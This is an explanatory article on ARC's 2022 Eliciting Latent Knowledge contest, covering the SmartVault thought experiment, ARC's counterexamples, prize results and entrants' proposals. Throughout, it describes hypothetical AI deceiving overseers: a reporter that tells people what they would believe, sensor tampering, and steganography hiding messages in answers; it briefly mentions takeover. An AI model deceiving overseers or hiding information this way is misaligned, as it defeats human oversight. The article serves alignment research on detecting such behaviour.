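# The ELK prize of 2022: published proposals, ARC's counterexamples and what entrants learned

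## The problem ARC posed and the rules of the contest

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. A capable model may have information that its overseers lack and cannot check, and the problem is to train it to honestly answer questions about that information. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research organisation then about a year old, described ELK in December 2021. In January and February 2022, ARC ran a public contest for solutions, which drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000.

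### A diamond and a camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained the problem through a story. An AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators, to protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a clever robber. The core of the AI is a predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show next, given what it has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose forecast looks good to people.

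The problem arises when the actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. A sequence that ends with footage of a diamond on its pedestal may have kept the diamond safe, or it may have replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. The footage looks the same in each case, so the owner approves the plan. Christiano and colleagues did not object to extra cameras, but they did not want to depend on them. A sophisticated enough plan might defeat every camera, and an owner who must keep adding sensors to guard the diamond against the security system itself is already in a bad position.

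If a thief tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the theft, and the predictor correctly forecasts that image, then the tampering must appear somewhere in the predictor's internal calculations. In that sense, the predictor knows about the tampering. To extract this knowledge, ARC proposed adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. An honest "no" would let the owner reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

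### Why the labels cannot tell the two reporters apart

The natural way to train a reporter is on human answers. People cannot answer reliably in the hard cases, so the training data would come from easy ones, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is crude enough for people to spot. The hope is that a reporter that learns to answer correctly in the easy cases will also answer honestly in the hard ones.

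To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagined that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, used to calculate the probability of each value given what has been observed. The two nets need not share any concepts. A human might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. ARC wanted the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's conclusions into human terms by searching the points for the diamond and naming its location. ARC feared that it would instead be a *human simulator*, which uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person would conclude, and gives that answer.

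| | Diamond safe | Diamond stolen, camera tampered with |
|---|---|---|
| Camera footage | Diamond on pedestal | Diamond on pedestal |
| Predictor's internal state | Diamond present | Diamond gone, footage false |
| Human's answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Yes | Yes |
| Direct translator's answer | Yes | No |
| Human simulator's answer | Yes | Yes |

The training data include cases like those in the left-hand column, along with thefts that anybody could see. If *t(x)* is the direct translator's answer in situation *x* and *h(x)* is the human simulator's, then *t(x)* = *h(x)* for every *x* in the training set. Both reporters therefore have the same loss (the penalty for wrong answers that training tries to reduce), and the labels favour neither. Adding cases from the right-hand column would favour the human simulator, because the human labeller would write "yes" and the direct translator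 would be penalised for saying "no". Ordinary labelling mistakes have the same effect, since the human simulator copies them and the direct translator does not.

None of this proves that training would produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues claimed only that it might, which was enough for a counterexample under their method.

### Builder and breaker

ARC treated research on ELK as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker replies with a test case, a concrete way the predictor and the human might work. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may then ask for more detail and argue that the scenario contradicts itself or that training would find the good reporter. If the argument holds, the breaker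 needs a new case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

In another round, a human operates the vault, tries to fool a human observer, and then labels the data. The operator knows which trick was used, so the labels are correct even in cases where the observer would be wrong. For example, if the camera has a hundred software flaws, the operator might exploit number 9 while the observer checks only 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer therefore does badly. The breaker responds with a reporter that reasons like a more thorough human who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter matches the operator's labels but still misses an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

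A counterexample has to be a clear failure. Christiano and colleagues required the breaker to argue that the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. The people watching may well be fooled, but the question must concern something concrete that they can easily understand, such as whether the diamond is in the room. Cases where it is debatable whether an event amounts to tampering do not count. The breaker does not have to show that the case is likely, because the strategy must not fail for any predictor that could work in the way described.

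Newcomers found this last rule hard to grasp, and there is an example in the comments under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center post that set out the contest's terms. One reader proposed punishing the reporter for deceiving a very weak evaluator, then a slightly stronger one, and so on up to human level, in the hope that it would learn never to deceive. A respondent objected that it might instead learn to answer as the strongest evaluator would, which would also earn a perfect score. The reader replied that the reporter never sees that evaluator's labels. The respondent answered that the breaker may suppose this ability is easier to learn than honest translation, and that the builder must then give a compelling argument that the reporter will not learn it.

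ARC had two reasons for setting such a severe standard. It feared that methods that work on AI of roughly human ability would fail soon after AI passed that level, with little warning or time to replace them. It also thought the worst case might be easier to study, because researchers can quickly rule out ideas with simple imaginary examples instead of waiting for experiments. Some participants came to doubt the standard.

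### Cost

A solution also had to be competitive, meaning it could add only a little to the computation needed to train the same AI without any safeguard. Without this condition, a builder could make the attractive proposal that AI assistants help people do science until the people understand everything the predictor does. The breaker answers that gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model step by step to reduce its loss, may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than any process of explanation that people can follow. Training the assistants might then take much more computation than training the vault's AI.

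In the comments, a respondent told Alignment Research Center (ARC) readers that the predictor's own training must stay as it is, but that training the reporter might take roughly 10% as much computation. A method that doubled the reporter's computation would raise that only to 20%, which is tolerable. Forcing the predictor to think in human concepts is unacceptable because it could make the predictor worse, and a developer who skipped that step would have the stronger system. ARC admitted in the same thread that it emphasized computation partly for ease of exposition. With unlimited computation, the "do science" strategies do seem to work, and the counterexamples to them get stranger.

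### The nine features entrants had to handle

For the contest, Alignment Research Center staff condensed the known counterexamples into nine features of the two Bayes nets. A new proposal had to work in a world with all nine, unless the entrant explained why some of them were impossible or inconsistent with one another.

Two of the nine make honest translation difficult. The predictor's concepts may differ so much from human ones that the rule for converting between them is very complex, and each human concept may depend on a fixed share of an enormous predictor, so applying the rule takes a lot of computation. Three more make imitation easier, because the human's net is simpler than the predictor's, reasoning within it takes little computation, and a model can sometimes predict what a person will believe before it has worked out the truth.

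Together, these five features defeat the most obvious regularizers, which are extra terms in the training objective meant to favour one kind of model over another. A penalty on complexity or computing time is supposed to discourage simulating a human, but here it may favour the simulator. A penalty on reading the later stages of the predictor's calculation also fails if the simulator can get its answer from the early ones. However, ARC could not rule out that an entrant would find a way to generate questions that are hard for the simulator.

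The predictor may perform a huge computation yet have a very short description, much as a few physical laws can govern a vast simulation. This blocks schemes that identify the honest reporter by how much it helps compress the predictor, because the predictor's description may already be too short to compress further.

The remaining three concern tampering. The predictor may foresee tampering in cases where people notice nothing suspicious. Once the tampering has happened, there may be no further action that would expose it, because the camera and the controls may by then be connected to a convincing simulation. Undetectable tampering may also have nothing in common with detectable tampering that humans can recognize, so examples of detectable tampering may not help identify the undetectable kind.

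ARC also warned that the breaker would usually look for cases where "you get what you train for", meaning that the model gives whatever answers minimise the loss, honest or not. It suspected that better data would never be enough and that a solution would have to "open up the black box", with a term in the loss that depends on the model's internal structure as well as its behaviour. Entrants could still propose penalties on behaviour, but ARC said it would hold those to a higher standard.

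### Prizes and purposes

An entrant could win $5,000 without solving ELK by submitting a proposal that handled every counterexample on the list, so that the breaker would have to specify something new to defeat it. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal that it had not considered and that either seemed sufficiently promising or required a new idea to break. It offered intermediate sums for other entries, including those that supplied a new counterexample or clarified part of the problem. Someone who made several submissions would earn at least what the best one deserved, but perhaps not much more. ARC reserved the final decision for itself and acknowledged that the rules of the game were not fully precise.

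ARC also offered money for promising ideas it had already thought of, which suggests it wanted more than solutions. Its staff explained that a major purpose was to support people in "understanding the problem well enough to start contributing". Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board and publicly urged people to enter, said the contest existed mostly to find researchers ARC might hire. ARC then consisted of two people, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, and it worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated the experience they needed. The contest could serve both purposes, because anyone who produced a decent proposal had learned the problem along the way and given ARC a sample of their work.

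Entrants filled in a copy of a template document and shared it with ARC, giving ARC permission to comment in case it had questions. The original plan, as quoted by a reader of the LessWrong copy of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, was to judge entries until the end of January and perhaps stop earlier or later depending on the number of entries. The reader complained that this uncertainty made it risky to invest time. ARC then set a deadline of 10 February 2022 and later moved it to 15 February. In practice, it accepted entries that had arrived by the time the reviewer opened the inbox at about 10 a.m. Pacific time on 16 February.

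ARC invited clarifying questions in the comments, "no matter how 'dumb' they are", and said it would do its best to answer all of them. Anyone could also email ARC a rough outline. ARC said it would reply with a short verdict, ranging from "This qualifies" through a request for more clarity on some issue to "This definitely doesn't qualify", but it did not promise each entrant a counterexample. It warned that it might run out of time even for the short verdicts.

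### Who could publish what, and when

The terms on publication worked as follows.

1. By submitting, an entrant gave ARC permission to post the idea under the entrant's name.
2. If several entries rested on a similar idea, ARC might describe it in a comment under the rules, with credit and a counterexample.
3. From then on, every new submission had to handle that counterexample as well as the original list.
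4. Entrants could publish their own proposals once the contest was over, or once ARC had posted a counterexample. When someone asked about putting up a blog post at the time of submission, the Alignment Research Center said it would prefer entries to stay private until 15 February.

ARC had already applied the third rule before the contest opened. It gave retroactive prizes to four people for earlier proposals ($5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit) and added the relevant counterexamples to the list. Each broken proposal thus made the contest harder for later entrants, which gave people a reason to enter early. It could also save later entrants from repeating the idea, but only if ARC posted it, which the rules left to ARC's discretion. While the contest was still running, ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* announced that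 summaries of the proposals, with their counterexamples, would follow after the deadline.

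## ARC's published counterexamples and prize results

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published counterexamples both before and after the contest. Shortly before the contest opened, its *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* answered ideas from David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had sent ARC a counterexample along with his idea. The proposals rested on the hopes that if an AI tampered with one sensor, another sensor or a further experiment might reveal it, and that tampering people cannot see might resemble tampering they can. ARC granted that both hopes might hold in practice but described situations in which they would fail.

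### Extra sensors and further experiments

One proposal was to install extra cameras and microphones that the predictor never has to forecast, and show their readings to the people who label the data. ARC's counterexample was a better human simulator, which forecasts every sensor and then gives the answer a person would infer from all of them. If the AI can detect the extra sensors or guess where people put them, forecasting them all may take little more computation than forecasting a single camera.

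A variant would train a model to predict what any described sensor would show, including sensors nobody had installed. The training data, however, would describe only real sensors. If the model could detect that a described sensor did not exist, it might instead predict what usually happens when someone enters a false description in the dataset. Even a complete set of readings might not help. ARC imagined an AI that fills the room with tiny machines that can fake the result of almost any test. If someone breaks an egg, the machines make a cracking sound and quickly produce a yolk.

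Another proposal was to have a second AI investigate afterwards by looking for an experiment that exposes the tampering, such as an x-ray showing that the room is empty. But an AI asked for convincing evidence could produce it by tampering with something itself, and if it can do so in any room, the evidence is worthless. One fix is to treat a room as suspect if a short sequence of actions leads to something that looks wrong, since exposing an existing trick should take fewer actions than staging a new one.

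ARC replied with a hypothetical example in which an AI spends 10*N* + 100 time steps tampering, and it then takes *N* steps to undo the work and reveal the problem. The example also assumes that a simple tampering attempt takes 200 steps, so an untouched room is 200 steps away from looking wrong.

| *N* | Steps spent tampering | Steps to undo | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 10 | Suspect, since 10 is less than 200 |
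| 100 | 1,100 | 100 | Still suspect, since 100 is less than 200 |
| 300 | 3,100 | 300 | Looks safer than an untouched room |

ARC gave the figures in the first two rows but mistakenly wrote that 100 steps is more than it would take to tamper from scratch. Its own simple attempt takes 200 steps. Any *N* above 200 makes the intended point, provided that the fake readings would also hide a fresh attempt. Undoing the tampering takes more steps the more effort went into it, while a simple attempt always takes the same number, so thorough enough tampering passes the test.

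The last proposal was that people might recognise a hidden trick by its likeness to an obvious one. For example, a thief who feeds a false picture to the camera could have fed it a slightly different one that was physically impossible. ARC replied that the sequence of actions may be brittle, so that a small change stops the tampering. In its extreme example, the AI begins by installing a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a hash, a short fingerprint calculated in advance. Changing action 34,279 then prevents the tampering, so people have no obvious version to compare with the hidden one. The tampering features on the contest's list of nine draw on these cases.

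### The awards

While the contest was still open, ARC judged the proposals it had received before 14 January 2022. It evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000. ARC said that eight people had won, although its list contains only seven different names. Sam Marks received the largest award, $20,000. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but he could not take the money because he was a member of ARC's board.

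Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the final totals. Of the 197 proposals, ARC chose 32 for prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave another 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. The awards totaled $274,000, so the 32 prizes averaged about $7,800. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. ARC had a counterexample or an objection to every family of proposals it described, including the prize-winning ones.

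### A reporter that is useful to another AI

The most popular winning strategy developed from a simpler one that fails. When a thief has fooled the camera, the direct translator's answers change with the facts while the human simulator's do not, so several entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A bad reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed (the number that starts off a random choice) to pick one of the worlds a person would think consistent with the footage, then describing that world. Its answers vary a great deal but carry no information about the diamond. The contest's list already covered this case, so the best of these proposals received only honorable mentions.

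The improvement was to reward useful variation in the reporter's answers. Developers would train an auxiliary model to perform a task using those answers, and reward the reporter when they helped. In the most common version, the task was to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. In others, the auxiliary model had to predict future observations, or attack or defend the sensors. Random answers contain traces of the activations used to seed them, but a model with limited computing power may be unable to recover any information from them. It can easily use an honest statement that the diamond is gone. ARC therefore thought the strategy most plausible when the auxiliary model has little computing power.

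ARC's first counterexample was simple steganography, hiding information in answers that look ordinary. If a reporter has eight ways to phrase "the diamond is on the pedestal", its choice of phrasing can encode three bits of information. The auxiliary model learns the code and uses it to perform its task well, so the reporter gets its reward even though the plain meaning of its answers is still whatever a human would believe.

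The reporter can also hide information in its answers to questions people are unsure about, because the training labels do not constrain those answers. Suppose there are 1,000 such yes-or-no questions, and the true answer to each is "yes" nine times in ten. True answers then carry at most about 0.47 bits each, or 470 bits in total. A reporter that ignores the truth and uses each answer as a symbol in a code can send 1,000 bits, so honesty is the worse strategy by this measure.

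Many entrants anticipated the problem. Some removed differences of wording or allowed only questions with a few possible answers, which prevents the reporter from encoding a message in its phrasing. Others required the answers to be consistent with one another. If one answer is that a thief entered by the window, another cannot be that the window never opened, so the reporter cannot invent each answer separately. To send a message, it has to find an entire coherent world whose description encodes that message, and the search might take far more computation than honest translation.

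ARC's harder counterexample was a world in which the search is easy because some facts have no bearing on the others. Its simplest example was the dark side of the moon. A reporter can give any answer about what is happening there without contradicting its answers about the vault, so it can use its answers about the moon as a code. Entrants could easily exclude questions about the moon, but not questions about tampering. If people think somebody may have tampered with the camera, the footage leaves a great deal open, including whether anyone did, who it was and how they did it. A bad reporter might therefore choose its answer about whether tampering took place, which is what the owner most needs to know, according to the message it has to send.

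ARC claimed only that the encoding is efficient in some possible worlds. It did not show that a reporter could always hide information this way, and it acknowledged that doing so may be intractable.

### A reporter whose answers change smoothly

ARC listed only one entrant, Sam Marks, under another winning strategy, which requires the reporter to be continuous. A small change in the world should produce only a small change in the reporter's answers.

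Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and the time halves with each attempt after that. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and, in ARC's example, goes up entirely between two frames. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, and so are the direct translator's descriptions of them. The human simulator's answer changes from "gone" in attempts one to nine, because a viewer would see the screen going up, to "safe" in attempt ten.

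The jump can occur because the human simulator infers the state of the room from the footage. Even if the footage depends continuously on the state of the room, the inverse of a continuous function need not be continuous. This suggests a regularizer in which developers find pairs of situations where the predictor's activations are very close, and penalise the reporter if its answers differ a lot. They could restrict the test to questions whose answers people expect to change smoothly, such as the positions of objects.

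However, similar activations may not represent similar worlds. ARC imagined a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the text but greatly changes the world it describes. With this predictor, the direct translator's answers have to change abruptly whenever a "not" appears, and the human simulator may well be smoother.

One could instead train the predictor to represent the world more continuously, but nobody knows whether a suitable representation exists in general. The quantities that might be used to enforce continuity can also jump. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later. ARC reported that it had not seen or found a definition of continuity that avoids such cases.

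### The other prize-winning families

| Strategy | Why it might favour honesty | Case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise the reporter for reading too much of the predictor | The human simulator needs the forecast footage, while the direct translator needs the results that led to it | Fewer activations may be enough to work out what a person will believe than to work out the truth |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | Compression may discard the details that reveal what a person will believe | The best compression may itself simulate a human and keep only the human's conclusions |
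| Use the reporter to make "what if" changes inside the predictor, and ask people whether the results are plausible | Changes that match real causes should have sensible effects | The reporter may check one fixed place for changes, read any change there as a coded "what if", and answer as a human would |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | An honest reporter should need only small updates to stay honest | A predictor may acquire a wholly new way of modelling the world, and simulating a human may be the cheaper way to cover it |
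| Let the predictor pass work to an AI that reasons in human terms | Only an honest description of the situation should bring back useful work | The predictor may describe a fictional room containing a computer, so that the other AI works out what that computer would output |

The counterexamples in the table vary in strength. ARC's counterexample to compression requires a way to approximate an ideal code with little computation, but the most naive method would list every possible world. ARC was unsure that the counterexample was computationally feasible and conceded that compression does seem to make a bad reporter's task harder.

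Entrants could limit what the reporter reads in several ways. If the reporter selects what to read for each question, it may select whatever best predicts the human's answer. A fixed set of activations prevents this, but the predictor may store a given fact in a place nobody can anticipate, and then even an honest reporter cannot find it. Random subsets help only if some contain enough for direct translation but too little for human simulation. If simulation needs far fewer activations than translation, almost every subset large enough for translation will also be large enough for simulation.

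The series of reporters is close to a view that ARC described as common among optimistic machine-learning researchers. They expect a system that is honest early in training to stay honest, because each small update is easier than a switch to dishonesty. ARC objected that a predictor may start to use a second way of modelling the world alongside the first. The honest reporter then needs a complete second translator, however little weight the predictor gives the second way at first. Adding a human simulator for the new part may be easier, which would make the reporter honest about some things and not about others.

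### The standard for a prize

ARC could object to the winning proposals as well as the losing ones, so it awarded prizes based on how much it had to assume to break a proposal. For example, ARC believed that a reporter can essentially always use steganography, hiding information in its phrasing or in its answers to uncertain questions, so a proposal that failed for this reason received at most an honorable mention. Other proposals won prizes because they forced ARC to assume that the reporter could efficiently encode information in its choice of a whole consistent world, which ARC called "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption".

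Other honorable mentions went to proposals that tried to detect the human simulator by its similarity to a model that predicts human behaviour. ARC's counterexample was obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but nobody can adapt it to another purpose. An obfuscated human simulator would not resemble the predictive model, and it might still be simpler and faster than a direct translator.

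Many proposals also fell into categories that, as a whole, won no prize. Some entrants wanted to train on a series of ever more careful human judgments, hoping the model would extrapolate to the truth, but it might instead learn to imitate a judge only somewhat better than the last one in the series. Others wanted to train in simulations where the truth is known, but ARC doubted that anyone could build simulations varied and realistic enough for the honesty to carry over to the real world. Selecting reporters that agree with one another helps only if some are already honest. Rewarding answers that help a person predict the video favours the human simulator, because its answers already fit that person's understanding of the world.

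ARC admitted that it had made many fuzzy judgment calls and that its standards had differed slightly between the first and second halves of the contest. It apologised for any mistakes but said it had no time to correct them. For one family of proposals, the counterexample had the same structure as one in the original ELK document but was not technically the same, and ARC was unsure whether such proposals deserved a prize. It also warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value.

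The number and quality of the proposals surprised ARC, which also said it had underestimated how much they would converge. Several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. The list of winners reflects this convergence, with 16 of its 29 entries under one heading, a reporter that is useful to another AI. The count is rough because ARC did not consistently list people under every heading in which they had won.

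### What became of the hope for a full solution

ARC was still optimistic when it announced the results. In an Alignment Forum comment (*All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*), Mark Xu wrote that ARC did not know how to solve ELK but thought it was making rapid progress. He expected ARC to get significantly closer within a year to either solving the problem or clearly understanding why it is hard. In the same discussion, ARC put the chance of solving the entire problem in the worst case at maybe one in three.

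The contest had asked for a loss function that favours an honest reporter. By the end of 2022, ARC instead hoped to do without translation and detect tampering by its mechanism, an approach it called mechanistic anomaly detection. The predictor normally forecasts coherent footage because there is a real room in front of the camera, but after tampering it does so because somebody designed a convincing fake. A method that could tell these two reasons apart inside the predictor could flag any forecast that looks good for an unusual reason.

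ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* used an analogy with prime numbers to explain how the plan could fail. The Fermat test for whether *n* is prime picks a random number *a* smaller than *n* and checks whether *a*ⁿ leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to footage of a safe diamond. A prime corresponds to a diamond that really is safe, and a Carmichael number corresponds to successful tampering. Better tests can tell primes from Carmichael numbers, but mathematicians lacked them until the 1970s, and a predictor might similarly lack a way to tell tampering from a safe diamond.

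If no efficient way to recognise tampering exists, the approaches in the original ELK document would be "complete non-starters". They try to give honest answers a low loss, but training could not then produce a reporter that recognises tampering. The author guessed a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out tampering.

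In October 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* described most of the approaches in ARC's ELK document as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing". ELK remained one of the problems ARC's new work was meant to help solve, but that work studied explanations of how neural networks produce their outputs. A 2025 notice on ARC's site said conceptual and theoretical progress was the fastest its writer had seen since first interning there in 2022. But a later comment from ARC's side, under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, said ARC "didn't really have a clear view in 2025", though its plan had since become much more concrete.

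The concrete part of ARC's plan is to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights, at least as accurately as by running it on samples. The link back to the vault is much weaker. In June 2026 the ARC researcher Michael Winer, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, listed mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient. Winer still valued it as a possible way to tell a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good "because the cameras were hacked". But nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and work on it was mostly on hold.

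Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gave it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, he added that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. The estimates of one in three, 20% and 10% are of different things, so they do not show a steady loss of confidence.

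Christiano also described what would remain of the original problem if ARC's methods worked. Researchers could estimate the probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, and that estimate would rise when a model tried to take over, unless people would not notice the takeover even if they investigated. For that case, Christiano wrote, researchers would still have to work out how to refer to the causes of what people observe, not only to the observations.

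### Gaps in the results

The families that ARC described cover about 90% of the submissions, and ARC published no account of the remaining 20 or so. It chose not to post all the submissions and encouraged entrants to post their own. It grouped the winners by strategy but did not say how much each won.

For most entries, ARC published only a paraphrase of the whole family of proposals and a counterexample to that paraphrase. This can leave out the parts of a proposal that mattered most. ARC noted that most proposals to limit what the reporter reads had other ingredients that required a more complex counterexample, but it did not set those out proposal by proposal. In the comments, one entrant objected that ARC had put a proposal in the wrong family and that the counterexample did not apply to it.

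## What entrants posted and how ARC answered

ARC left entrants to publish their own proposals, and only a minority did. Some had won, some disputed ARC's counterexample, and some wanted to know why they had lost. Their posts and the comments on them show in detail how particular ideas failed. But they are not a representative sample of ARC's answers to the 197 entries, because people who expected an embarrassing answer had little reason to post.

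### Predicting through human language

*ELK contest submission*, a prize-winning entry by Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, proposed splitting the AI into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder holds the model of the world and answers questions in ordinary language, so it serves as the reporter. The decoder must rely on the encoder's answers to predict the video.

Suppose a thief has put a screen in front of the camera, and the screen will tear in an hour. The decoder can forecast the tear only if it is given information about the screen. A direct translator would mention the screen, while a human simulator would describe an ordinary room, which would make the forecast wrong. Training therefore favours the direct translator if the training data include situations where a good forecast requires more understanding than people have.

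Supervised learning on the videos trains the whole system. The decoder chooses what to ask, so it also needs reinforcement learning, which rewards good choices. Human-labelled answers are meant to keep the encoder's language natural.

The entry by Krakovna, Varma and Kumar lists counterexamples to its own proposal. The encoder might hide information in its answers, or the decoder might ask "what was the input" and do all the computation itself, which would let a human simulator pass. They suggested penalising answers that are long or have high entropy, a measure of unpredictability. They also suggested training a second network to spot questions and answers that no human would write, and penalising those.

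A commenter doubted that steganography had such a simple solution. One of the entry's authors replied that the entropy penalty dealt with ARC's simple case, assuming that coded answers have higher entropy than true ones. The author agreed that it did not deal with the general case.

The penalty favours honesty when most of the true answers are "yes", because an efficient code then has higher entropy than honest answers. If the true answer is "yes" half the time, honest answers have as much entropy as the code, and the penalty cannot distinguish the two.

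ARC's summary placed this entry with others that reward a reporter for being useful to another AI. The full post reveals a further difficulty, since limiting the answers could make the forecasts worse. The entrants hoped that a high-level summary of the scene would be enough for good predictions. That seems optimistic, because in ARC's worst case the AI predicts well by using concepts that people lack, and those are hard to convey in a short exchange in human language.

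### A rough idea posted for correction

A simpler proposal failed for this reason. In the comments under the contest announcement, a reader posted two "stub" proposals. ARC had indicated that existing counterexamples were broadly meant to cover them, and the reader asked why.

One briefly sketched proposal was to reward the predictor for having concepts that people can understand. Researchers would study its network much as neuroscientists study a brain, and the predictor would score higher if they found the work easier and more interesting. A network with recognisable neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would score higher than one whose neurons matched no familiar concepts.

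The first reply was that this could weaken the predictor, which ARC's conditions rule out. According to the reply, the idea might still work in practice if the loss of accuracy were small and developers agreed to accept it, but ARC was not looking for that kind of solution.

The reader objected that this seemed to rule out every proposal, since they all try to move the AI from a human simulator to an honest reporter that takes more compute. The reader asked why moving it from alien concepts to familiar ones was worse. The answer was ARC's distinction between changing the predictor and changing the reporter, which takes much less compute.

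Another respondent objected that a network rewarded for looking interesting might develop neurons that look interesting but play no part in its calculations. The respondent thought the proposal might work if the researchers were good enough at their job, but most of the solution would then consist of advances that nobody had yet specified. To argue that the proposal works in general, the builder would have to show that for every alien model there is a comprehensible one that predicts equally well and is about as complex.

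ARC's results post does not discuss this proposal, but the thread provides two tests for any similar idea: whether it weakens the predictor, and whether appearance alone can earn the reward.

### A reporter that works backwards

The longest technical dispute took place under ARC's results post. The entrant P., probably the anonymous "P" ARC had listed as a $10,000 first-round winner, argued that another of their entries still had no known counterexample. That entry had received an honorable mention.

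An ordinary reporter starts with the predictor's activations and produces an answer. P.'s model starts with a question and an answer, and estimates how likely different activations are. If *Q* is the question, *A* a possible answer and *z* the predictor's activations, the model learns Pr(*z* | *Q*, *A*), the probability of those activations given that question and answer. Bayes' rule then turns this into a reporter:

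Pr(*A* | *Q*, *z*) ∝ Pr(*A* | *Q*) × Pr(*z* | *Q*, *A*)

The system tries every possible answer and picks the one with the highest product of two numbers: the answer's probability before the system looks at the activations, and the likelihood of the activations if that answer is true. Suppose the system starts by giving "yes, the diamond is there" a 90% chance. If the activations are a thousand times as likely under "no", the products are in the ratio 0.9 to 100, so the system picks "no", which now has a probability of about 99%. P. expected differences in likelihood this large to be normal, so the starting estimate would hardly matter.

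P. thought this would remove the human simulator's advantage of being simpler. An ordinary human simulator can ignore most of the predictor, but here every candidate has to generate the predictor's entire state. An honest model maps the word "diamond" directly to the predictor's representation of a diamond. A dishonest one must also work out which other situations would lead a person to say "diamond", so a complexity penalty would count against it.

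ARC replied that it had grouped the entry with proposals that reward a reporter for being useful to another AI, which fail because of steganography. P. answered that hidden messages would not help, because training scores the model on the probability it gives to the activations that occur, and on average the true probabilities earn the best score. Using a fact about the far side of the moon as a code would worsen the score.

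ARC's Paul Christiano then said he had understood the entry to mean that training rewards the system for predicting human answers. On that reading, a bad model could construct a scene that fits the answer, as a person would, and fill in the remaining activations at random. P. replied that the model had to predict the activations themselves, so random ones would give it a terrible score.

Christiano next assumed that the model would generate the activations one after another, each based on those before it. P. called this "probably the single worst model you could choose" and pointed to the first page of the proposal, which specified a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that generates all the activations from the question, the answer and a compact random code. Christiano then realised that he had been looking at P.'s submission number 2, while P. was defending number 5. He agreed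 that number 5 was the most promising version of the approach and seemed better than those that steganography could defeat.

He also had a new objection, which went roughly as follows.

1. In the training data, people's answers are right, so the model learns to expect that no hidden tampering has occurred.
2. The model fills in the predictor's state in some order, and it may reach the tampering before it reaches the fate of the diamond.
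3. Once it finds tampering, the likeliest explanation is that the person was mistaken, or that people are better at spotting tampering than the model had assumed.
4. If it settles on a mistake, it stops treating "the diamond is there" as evidence about the diamond.

The last step makes the reporter fail. If a thief has taken the diamond and faked the footage, a fooled person would still say "yes", so that state may fit "yes" better than "no". Bayes' rule then gives the human simulator's answer.

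Christiano said this was not yet a formal counterexample, and that P.'s proposal seemed somewhat harder to break than a penalty on using the later stages of the predictor's calculation. P. replied that people were always right in training, so the model would gain nothing there by distrusting them, but later marked that reply as no longer endorsed.

Another reader, interstice, asked whether the model would connect the word "diamond" both with the real diamond and with its image on camera. P. compared this to estimating a number from two noisy readings, where the best estimate is a weighted average. An AI trying to get the answer "yes" would then protect both the diamond and the image, which P. considered acceptable. But the average doesn't guarantee an honest answer when the two disagree, because the image may have the greater weight.

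Thomas, a newcomer who said he had no relevant qualifications, asked what would happen with activations unlike any in training. The model might assign them almost no probability under any answer. Rejecting such cases would be safe, he wrote, but would seem to defeat the purpose of having such a capable predictor.

Without the mix-up, P. might have won a full prize for this entry. But Christiano's new objection resembled one already on ARC's list, so the honorable mention may have been right for a different reason.

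### An entry that ARC answered only in part

An entrant using the pseudonym throwaway8238 submitted an analysis in January 2022 and received a short reply that commented on the part about the experience of working on the problem, but not on the analysis itself. After a follow-up message went unanswered, the entrant posted nearly the whole submission and asked whether it was "not even wrong", meaning too confused for anyone to refute.

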